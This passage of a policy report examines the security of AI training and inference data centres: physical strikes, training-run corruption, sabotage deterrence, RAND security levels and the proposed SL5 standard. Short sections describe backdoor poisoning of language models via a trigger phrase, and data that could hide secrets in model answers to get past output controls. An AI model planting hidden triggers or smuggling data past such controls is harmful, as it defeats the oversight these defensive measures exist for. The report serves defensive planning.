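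Perrigo, who wrote *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* for TIME, worked from the redacted version of the report and could not check much more. Harris and Harris told TIME that they had learned of an attack on a component at a similar data centre, which would have shut the site for months if it had succeeded. The article does not name the company or attacker, or give a date. Harris and Harris also said the full version had circulated inside the White House, which did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

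Harris and Harris say that many critical components are on back-order for several years, which is consistent with Wood Mackenzie's figures for transformers. They expect China, which makes many of these parts, to quietly lengthen delivery times so that it can supply its own data centres first. A site that loses a scarce part and has no replacement could therefore plausibly be out of service for months. The $20,000 price is harder to accept without the details, particularly because it comes from a firm whose business is advising on such threats. If the fix is as cheap as they say, some operators may have installed it since 2025.

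### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The war between Iran and the US and Israel provides much better evidence of how long physical damage lasts. In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight fires caused further damage.

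Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking, payments and other services. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), AWS warned from the start that recovery would take a long time because the damage was physical. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that AWS's status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the Emirates at the end of April, and that the company expected restoration to take several more months.

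On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three Emirati availability zones. Availability zones are groups of data centres within a region that are separate enough for one to keep working if another fails. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that a second Bahraini zone had failed in April, which took the whole region offline. The damage exceeded what AWS had designed its redundancy to withstand. Separate zones work well against accidents, which rarely strike two places at once, but an attacker can choose to hit several.

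Most customers had already moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. A developer could likewise save a model by keeping copies far from the cluster. Moving the training run would be harder than moving a bank's website, because the developer would need tens of thousands of free chips on one fast network. Haranas quotes Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, as saying that computing capacity is already scarce. None of the coverage suggests that a leading developer was training models at the damaged sites, so nobody has yet seen how such a run would survive a strike.

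The strikes also don't show how AWS would cope with a cyberattack. A hacker who shut down the same buildings through their control systems might leave nearly all the equipment intact. The outage could then last only hours, as in Ukraine, unless the hacker also broke parts that are hard to replace.

### Corrupting a training run

To corrupt a model, an attacker has to alter the data it learns from, the code that trains it or the calculations themselves.

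Developers collect much of their data from websites they don't control. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of either of two public image datasets for $60. The datasets were lists of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and change the content at those addresses. A publisher can prevent this by recording a hash of each file so that people who download the dataset later can reject altered copies, but this doesn't help if the material was already bad when the publisher collected it.

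Even a small amount of bad data may be enough to sabotage a model. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models a hidden behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones were trained on far more data. The researchers didn't test models as large as the leading ones, and it is unclear whether dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant as this harmless one.

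The clearest public accusation of tampering with training code concerns an insider. In October 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It denied online rumours that the episode involved more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. No state is publicly known to have corrupted a leading developer's training run, but a successful attempt might look like an ordinary bug. Requiring a second person to approve each change to the code would make tampering harder and leave a record of who made and approved it.

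Chips sometimes produce wrong answers without any attack. Engineers call this silent data corruption, because the machine keeps working and reports no error. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, and traced six to silent corruption. Google wrote in its report on the first Gemini models that it expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Google's engineers repeated calculations to find the faulty machines and scanned idle ones for defects. The same checks could catch an attacker who made a few chips miscalculate, perhaps through a tampered component. They would work less well if every chip had the same flaw, because the repeated calculation would give the same wrong answer.

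Developers also watch the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, and compare it with forecasts based on smaller models. A large deviation would quickly attract attention, so an attacker who wants to slow a project secretly has to keep the damage small. Hidden behaviour, however, may not change the loss noticeably, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the trigger.

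### The cost of a stopped run and a corrupted one

The imaginary Ohio developer described earlier rents 120,000 H100 chips for a training run of about four months. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the cluster costs

120,000 × $2 = $240,000 an hour.

If the run's chips failed as often as those that trained Llama 3, failures would interrupt it about every 25 minutes, so the developer might save a checkpoint every ten minutes. An attacker who stopped the run would then destroy at most ten minutes of work, worth $40,000, and the developer would also pay for any time the chips stood idle.

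Now suppose that someone corrupts the calculations on day 60, and engineers find out on day 90. Every checkpoint from those 30 days is suspect. The developer has to return to the one from day 60 and repeat a month of work:

30 × 24 × $240,000 ≈ $173 million.

If the developer had kept only the last two weeks of checkpoints, it would have no clean copy and would have to restart training from the beginning.

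| Event | Training work lost | Idle time | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run stopped and restarted at once | Up to 10 minutes | None | Up to $40,000 |
| Power off for six hours | Up to 10 minutes | 6 hours | $1.5 million |
| Corruption found after 30 days, clean checkpoint kept | 30 days | None | $173 million |
| Corruption found on day 90, no clean checkpoint | 90 days | None | $518 million |
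| Site disabled for six months | Up to 10 minutes, if a copy survives elsewhere | 180 days | $1 billion |

These figures leave out repairs, investigation and the advantage that competitors gain in the meantime. The last row also assumes that the developer keeps paying for the broken cluster and can't find another.

Keeping old checkpoints is a cheap defence by comparison. With common settings, a checkpoint that can restart training takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Saving one a day for the whole run would take about 1.6 petabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $32,000 a month by the end. But the developer would have to protect every copy from theft, and keep some where an intruder with control of the cluster could not alter or delete them.

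### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if states can sabotage each other's AI projects, the threat of sabotage might discourage them from racing. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

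*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would rather sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, than wait for it to succeed. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might gain power over all the others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would be able to sabotage the project because it depends on enormous, conspicuous data centres that are hard to defend. A government that expected such sabotage would have less reason to try for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

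A state would escalate in steps, first spying on its rival and then secretly degrading the rival's AI training. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and only as a last resort strike the data centres physically. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to each other, build data centres away from cities and work towards inspections. They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

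Covert corruption is hard to reconcile with deterrence, because a developer that doesn't know about the sabotage may blame a bug and carry on. The attack then delays the project without warning anybody. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds that the victim need not know who did it, because the general risk of sabotage is enough to deter. But governments would have to believe in that risk, and probably only discovered attacks would persuade them.

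*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which states threaten sabotage as a possible default. It lists as precedents the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states sabotage technology they fear. They are weaker evidence that the threat of sabotage deters states, since Iran continued its programme and North Korea built the bomb. The sabotage was also not mutual in the way MAIM requires.

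### Detection, escalation and dispersed computing

A state can't deter a rival's project unless it knows about it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold accepts that states can watch chips and data centres, but thinks that better algorithms could matter just as much and are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though they were watching Chinese AI closely. A state might also mistake chips bought for an ordinary cloud service for a bid for superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it, and that spying good enough to monitor a rival would also allow a state to steal from it.

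Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. They also think that inspections could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. Their first point is fair, but it doesn't solve the visibility problem. Satellite images can reveal a large campus, but not whether the AI systems inside are doing research on their own. Inspections would require a degree of cooperation that Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say states will accept only once deterrence is working.

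Escalation is a harder problem for the theory. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotaging an American data centre was too dangerous, which would make its threat to do so not credible. They also doubt that states would recognise in time which AI projects were worth risking a war over. The nuclear powers know what a missile launch looks like, but AI improves gradually, and no single advance clearly calls for an attack.

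In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether a credible threat of sabotage would be enough to make a state stop its AI programme. A state that stops loses its programme, which is roughly what sabotage would do, so it might as well continue. The losses are not quite equal, because a state that stops voluntarily keeps its data centres and can use them for other work. But that might not persuade a government to stop if it thought it was close to winning.

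Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without stopping a project. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less alarming methods. Gradual escalation would also give it several chances to back down. They deny that deterrence needs precise limits, noting that no cyberattack has brought down the US power grid even though the US government has never said exactly what would provoke retaliation. This example arguably helps their critics more, because if fear of American retaliation protects the grid, it should also protect American data centres, deterring the would-be saboteur rather than the state developing AI.

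The theory also depends on AI projects staying easy to hit. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre, continue the run at another site, spread training over many locations or move underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they can't easily go underground. This still reasonably describes the biggest sites in 2026. For the longer term, a commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that states could agree to keep their computing centralised, or threaten any large underground project during construction.

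MAIM therefore conflicts with much of the security advice developers receive, because measures that keep out thieves also make covert sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other covert methods, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this and advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A developer would find it hard to follow that advice without becoming more exposed to criminals and to states that want to steal its models.

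Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, has since helped develop the opposite approach. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to keep working through an attack, so that a rival would gain little by attacking. A developer would need to store copies of its models at distant sites, keep spare electrical transformers and have access to a second cluster. These measures would also help after an accident.

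## Security levels and standards proposed for AI data centres

Spare copies of a model at distant sites help a developer recover from an attack, but the developer must guard every copy. The protection they need depends on who might attack them, so RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a site should withstand. A site at SL3, for instance, should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, which RAND classes as OC3.

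### What each level adds

For each level, RAND consulted experts and compiled a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimated to be the minimum needed. The lists are cumulative, so a site at SL4 also has every measure listed for SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers of defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins, access logs, software updates within two weeks | Not specified |
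| SL2 | Most professionals looking for easy targets | Hardware security keys, outside penetration tests, security staff on call at all hours | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Background checks, far fewer people with access, two approvals for changes to sensitive code | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, a security team of about 100 | 4 |
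| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation or sealed modules, armed guards, no one working alone | 8 |

RAND calls a layer of defence independent if it would hold even after every other layer had failed. States are likely to have several unknown software flaws ready to use, so RAND wants more layers at the higher levels. Suppose an attacker has a one in five chance of getting through each layer. The chance of getting through all of them is then

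- (1/5)^2, or 1 in 25, with two layers
- (1/5)^4, or 1 in 625, with four
- (1/5)^8, or about 1 in 390,000, with eight.

Real layers are less independent than this, partly because the same administrators may run several of them.

The benchmarks cover insider threats only from SL3 up, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL4, the developer also builds its most critical protections into special hardware instead of relying on ordinary computers and software. Strong security in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, such as a forgotten copy of the weights.

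### Who can read the weights

At SL1, the developer lets the groups of employees who need the model weights open them, and the storage system records which account did so and when. Anyone in those groups can copy the file.

At SL2, model weights may be stored on servers but never on laptops. The whole development team can have access, but its members must log in with a hardware security key and use it again after a short interval, such as a minute. Security staff search the company's network for stray copies of the weights, or block people from making them.

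SL3 takes away the ability to simply open the file, even from authorised staff. RAND suggests three ways for them to work with the weights instead:

- through functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer
- on a server where researchers can run any code they like but can take out only a little data, perhaps 1 gigabyte each per month
- in a room whose computers have no outside connection, and which nobody may enter or leave with an electronic device

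RAND proposes letting up to 100 people use the output-limited server, 50 use the isolated room, and 20 make copies. The server's functions are hard to check because one that returns a single weight looks harmless, but an engineer could extract the whole model by calling it once for every weight.

Under these quotas, one researcher would need 12 years to extract the 144-gigabyte compressed model from the earlier example, but an attacker who controlled all 100 accounts would need about six weeks. RAND separately suggests limiting the server's total output to 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a 2-terabyte model that is 20 gigabytes, less than two researchers' combined quotas. These figures are illustrative, and each developer would have to work out its own.

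At SL4, people can reach the weights only through purpose-built hardware that accepts a few kinds of request, such as to answer a question or fine-tune the model, and cannot run other programs. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. Any change to this interface's code has to wait at least 24 hours, so that a colleague has time to notice and block it. Otherwise, an intruder who took over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

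At SL5, nobody can read the weights of a model in everyday use, because they are inside the kind of sealed module described earlier. Training and some research still need direct access, so RAND would confine that work to a completely isolated network. Several people would have to approve anything leaving the network, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave in any form. If staff lost the key to a copy of the weights, they could never recover that copy, because any method for recovering the key could also be used to steal it.

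RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights defines five levels for protecting them, matching those for model weights. The strictest control on weights cannot be applied to insights, because researchers have to know a method to use it, whereas they can use a model without reading its weights.

### Judgement in place of tests

The levels are expert benchmarks, and nobody has tested them by building a data centre to each level and measuring which attackers get in. RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It also words its claims more cautiously at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations.

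RAND's experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The experts also found it easier to agree on which measures belonged on a list than on which mattered most. A developer that can afford only half the measures therefore can't tell from the benchmarks which half to choose. The experts did overwhelmingly agree on the value of modern, well-run basic infrastructure and of confidential computing. But RAND wanted confidential computing to withstand physical attack, and noted that the GPU versions available in 2024 did not.

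### What existing standards cover and miss

Companies usually demonstrate their security through general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. The Foundation for American Innovation checked the most widely used of these, and several from NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, against the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train leading models. It found that many of the controls apply and provide a necessary foundation, but that the standards, which were not designed for AI training, leave gaps in six areas.

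| Area | What ordinary security practice relies on | What is different in a training cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network traffic | Inspecting data as it enters and leaves the site | Most data moves between accelerators inside it |
| Management systems | Protecting administrators' accounts and tools | One compromised tool can affect the whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | Choosing suppliers and setting terms for them | Few suppliers, and many more parts with their own firmware |
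| Checkpoints | Protecting backups so that work can resume | Each backup is also a portable copy of the model |
| Detection and response | Monitoring traffic and isolating suspect machines | Too much traffic to monitor, and isolation stops the run |
| Physical security | Guards, locks and cameras | States may also pick up electrical and radio emissions |

Cost is one obstacle to responding to a suspected intrusion. Shutting down the imaginary Ohio cluster for a day to look for an intruder would cost about $5.8 million in rent, so managers might want strong evidence before they agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends preparing plans for such incidents, with agreed names for events such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning. It also wants operators to treat checkpoint storage and the management network as among the most sensitive systems on the site.

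It recommends writing a future standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls that American agencies and many companies already use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, filling in the blanks NIST left in them and adding guidance. Auditors would have to learn only what is new. IAPS also wants a dedicated standard, introduced in phases that start with today's best practice and later add protection against states. Governments could then require it in contracts and export licences, and insurers could use it to compare sites.

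The US government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST has taken an early step with SP 800-239, a July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson. NIST already had security guidance for scientific supercomputers, so Guo and Tomlinson examined how AI sites differ. They found that AI sites are more exposed because they may answer requests from the public, fetch outside data while they work and share chips among customers. For example, if an operator doesn't clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read data left by the previous one.

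Besides zero trust and human approval, Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging every request and answer at the public gateway and designing security in from the start. Their advice is sensible but general, and doesn't, for example, suggest a rate for an egress limit. A company couldn't be certified against the draft, and Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that there are no established standards for AI data centres yet. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September.

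The draft covers only the computing environment. It excludes the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff, which NIST plans to address in related work.

Most of these documents are American, though ISO/IEC 27001 is international. A cluster in Europe or Asia has the same gaps in its network and checkpoints. China's general standard for information systems, GB/T 22239-2019, was not written for AI training either, but it also links its security levels to types of attacker. Level 3 systems should withstand organised outside groups, and level 4 systems hostile organisations with a state's resources.

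### A standard that begins with the slow parts

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the most ambitious proposal, is a standard for the highest security level and begins with buildings, suppliers and staff. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security engineers from leading AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies.

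The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to adopt it now. Six months is enough time to change password rules, but not to put up a shielded building, develop a new chip or assemble a thoroughly vetted workforce, so version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. A full standard would need many more, including most of those in existing government baselines.

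The main intended user is a developer close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so they can propose a network with no outside connections, even though it could not serve a public chatbot. Within that network, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models.

The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, the approach the Foundation for American Innovation had recommended a few weeks earlier. Its 43 controls come from ten of the control families in SP 800-53.

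| Family | Controls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and communications protection | 11 | Encrypted connections between chips |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Physical inspection of critical parts |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features written into chip contracts |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that reject unsigned firmware |
| Access control | 4 | Two people to authorise work on the weights |
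| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Entrances with two interlocking doors |
| Personnel security | 3 | Repeated background checks |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved programs may run |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity to each other |
| Program management | 1 | A team that watches for insider threats |

For example, NIST's control SC-7(21) requires an organisation to isolate certain components that support certain functions, but leaves both blank. In their overlay, Thiergart and colleagues specify the weight enclaves as the components and any work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training, as the functions. Each enclave must be in a single facility and may not have a direct network link to another enclave. Staff must carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Experiments that AI systems write and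 run take place outside the enclaves, so unreviewed code never runs beside the weights. A developer has to plan for the single-facility rule before it builds, because all the chips that train a protected model on a fast shared network must fit on one site.

SA-4, the control on purchasing, requires the developer's contracts for AI chips to specify an identity fixed at the factory, memory that the server's main processor cannot read, encrypted links to other chips and resistance to tampering. Chip makers have to include these features before they send a design for manufacture, so customers need to request them years before the chip goes on sale. SA-4 also requires shielded racks for the most sensitive systems. To protect against eavesdropping, the racks must weaken emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

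PS-3 covers background checks. Staff fill in a private version of SF-86, the form used for US government security clearances. The company assigns each job one of five sensitivity levels and repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. For the top two levels, it also interviews the person and their referees. Only people at the highest level may enter the most secure areas unescorted or act as escorts. If vetting starts too late, the building could be finished before anyone is qualified to escort the engineers.

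### What the SL5 Task Force has not settled

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state. They allow offices and data centres within the wider SL5 network to connect through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different maker, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. But they don't yet trust this arrangement enough to connect the enclaves with it.

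If such links can't be secured, training one model across several sites would become very difficult. The gradients for a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A cluster that combined them every ten seconds would do so 8,640 times a day, while a courier might make one trip. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites would synchronise once a day by courier.

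Developers are moving in the opposite direction. Guo and Tomlinson report that Microsoft is joining distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together, and warn that attackers could target such connections to intercept or alter the traffic. Well-encrypted data is of little use to someone who taps a cable, so the main uncertainties are whether the encryption devices have hidden flaws and whether their keys could be stolen.

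Vetting is another open question. Thiergart and colleagues think a private company may need the government's help to screen people well enough, because it cannot search intelligence files. There is also no agreed equivalent for checks on foreign staff, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring that Thiergart and colleagues want. European developers could face similar legal limits.

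Outside data could also carry an attack, such as documents that plant hidden behaviour in a model. The standard requires a developer to hold all outside data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review what the software flags. If the software wrongly flagged one token in 10,000 from a training set of 10 trillion, reviewers would have a billion tokens to read, or about 750 million words. That would take one person nearly 30 years of full-time work. The standard lets reviewers check a sample instead. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening doesn't stop sophisticated attackers, and that a solution will need research breakthroughs.

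An American government agency normally accredits buildings for top-secret material, but under Thiergart and colleagues' version 0.1, the company's own security chief or site security manager would approve the building. They list as unresolved whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

### Why training is harder to isolate

A site that trains models gives attackers more opportunities to get something in or out than a site that only runs a finished model. Training rewrites the weights every few seconds across thousands of chips, takes in huge datasets, and needs engineers to repair failures and change the code. A site that only runs a finished model can use the same program for months, its weights never change, and its requests and answers are small.

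A stricter version of the sealed module in RAND's SL5 benchmark would protect a model's weights better but allow less research. For example, researchers choose a formula for calculating the loss when they train a model. If the module let them use any formula and see the result, they could design formulas whose results revealed the weights. The modules would also have to exchange information with one another during training, and RAND does not know how to do this safely at full speed.

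RAND expects training to take place on an isolated network. Staff would load the finished weights into a module there, and the module would be the only storage device allowed to leave.

### A data centre that only runs trained models

In August 2026, RAND proposed the secure inference data centre, a purpose-built SL5 facility for running models after training. The design divides the site's systems into strictly separated zones, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically gain access to the others.

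Data diodes, which carry information in one direction only, connect the zones. A typical diode is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so software cannot reverse the flow. An operator could use an inward diode to load a new model into a protected zone without creating a way to copy it out.

Users still need answers, so some data has to leave the zone that holds the model. RAND's design uses formally verified protocols for exchanges between zones. A protocol is a set of rules for what each side may send and when. Engineers formally verify it by proving mathematically that it has certain properties in every possible case, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases someone tries. The proof guarantees only those properties. If the rules allow any text as an answer, for example, a proof that the system follows them would not rule out a secret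 hidden in the text.

RAND's design is equally strict at every level, from the overall concept to the circuits, and omits any feature the site doesn't need. The fixed software and restricted access would be difficult for a company that updates its chatbot every week. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND believes operators can build such sites today with proven technology. This is compatible with its 2024 study, which said SL5 was not yet possible, because the new design gives up model training and much of the flexibility of a commercial service. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so no one can yet test a finished site by trying to break into it.

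### What SL5 would cost

The most specific public cost estimate is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme by Sella Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study. Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars, but does not separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centres. A gigawatt of ordinary AI data centre, including its chips, also costs tens of billions, so the extra expense of SL5 could be a small or large part of the total. The proposal would have the government own the facilities and run them through partnerships with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

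Security staff would probably be a minor expense. If the 100 people in RAND's SL4 team cost $400,000 each a year, the team would cost $40 million a year. The hypothetical Ohio cluster costs about $2.1 billion a year to rent. If security rules wasted a tenth of its time, the loss would be $210 million a year, about five times the cost of the team.

Lost research speed is therefore the bigger concern, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would cause it. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible. The experts were just as divided over egress limits, which some considered very useful and almost painless, and others considered useless and harmful to legitimate work.

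Some of the disruption would start well before SL5. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings gives users full access to the weights, which SL3 does not allow. In the SL5 Task Force's enclaves, programmers could not try out code interactively. They would have to test and sign each change before it ran there, but could experiment more freely elsewhere on the network.

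Nevo points out that a company that accepted these costs alone would lose ground to its rivals. Like the Task Force, Nevo therefore recommends developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. This takes less time away from research, but the developer remains exposed until it switches. If a state stole the weights during the six months of preparation, the new building would protect only later models.

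### Whether older sites can be upgraded

IAPS argues that including security in the original design is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features cannot be added later at all. Companies are building AI data centres so quickly that each year of delay means more sites without these features. Thiergart and colleagues agree that developers cannot add the measures that take longest to implement at short notice.

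Nevo is more open to upgrades and wants the government to study which existing public and commercial facilities it could convert. The difficulty of converting a facility probably differs by component. An operator can replace login systems, add guards and separate networks in almost any building. It can also buy shielded racks, but the SL5 standard requires a shielded room as well, with no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling. An operator can't add missing security features to a chip's circuits later, so an old site would need new chips. Developers replace their chips every few years anyway, so the building is the more lasting obstacle.

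A small inference site would be easier to convert than a training campus. Nevo proposes starting with pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. In an emergency, these facilities could also house a model found to be dangerous only after it was trained.

### Whether anything would stop a top-priority operation

In 2024, RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Later proposals are largely consistent with this view and restrict the internet connection. The SL5 Task Force proposes removing it, while RAND's inference design permits only tightly controlled exchanges.

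Isolation makes an attack harder, but Stuxnet showed that a state can reach machines that have no internet connection. A state could also bribe staff or tamper with parts before delivery, which is why much of the SL5 standard concerns people and suppliers. The experts who think no system can withstand every attack may be right about an attacker with a billion dollars and several years. But if the theft takes three years, the stolen model may no longer be worth having.

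Better evidence would have to come from realistic attacks. Nevo suggests that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials. If they failed to get in, that would be much stronger evidence of security than a completed checklist, though it would not prove that a foreign service would also fail. Developers outside the United States would need their own governments to run such tests, or would have to trust American agencies with details of their weaknesses.

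### How long it would take

Nevo wrote in 2025 that the United States would still be years from being able to protect its AI systems, even if national security depended on it the next day. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is two to three years away. Meeting it depends on chip makers, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether chips with the required features will be available in time.

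The target may also be too late for its main purpose. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project page of its host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the present path AI systems will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

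## What developers and governments have put in place

A developer that hopes to adopt SL5 in 2028 or 2029 must rely on its current protections until then. Companies describe these protections in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025 and found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary.

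### Which attackers developers promise to stop

Anthropic designed its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page company report. The protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through a chain of unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop such states.

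ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which covers insiders as well as criminals. ASL-3 once excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing that ASL-3 was in force, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. According to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic expected people who wanted help with biological weapons to get round a model's safeguards instead of stealing the model, and thought that few employees could steal it anyway. This reasoning is reasonable if the danger is a terrorist with basic training, but it is a poor reason to leave out insiders if the thief is a state that wants the model for its own AI industry.

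| Developer and date of framework | Attackers it promises to stop | Attackers it excludes | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders, states using novel attacks | Chief executive and a designated officer; outsiders in some cases |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lists controls instead of attackers | None named | Internal safety group, board committee, outside security auditors |
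| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Those matching RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Top-priority state operations, by implication | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Hackers and thieves in general | None named | Senior managers |
| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated attackers who do not work for a state | States, by implication | Staff responsible for each risk |

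Google DeepMind's framework presents its levels as recommendations for the whole industry, though its entry looks the most ambitious. OpenAI sets two standards, High and Critical. It lists controls for High and says it would halt development of a model that reached Critical until it had determined which controls were needed. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic changed its policy four times between April and July 2026, so the other companies' 2025 entries may be out of date.

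Chinese developers have made more general promises. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, and 15 other companies signed commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including a commitment to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed an industry pledge that covers data and infrastructure security. Neither document specifies how capable an attacker the companies should be able to stop.

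### Anthropic's plans and who reviews them

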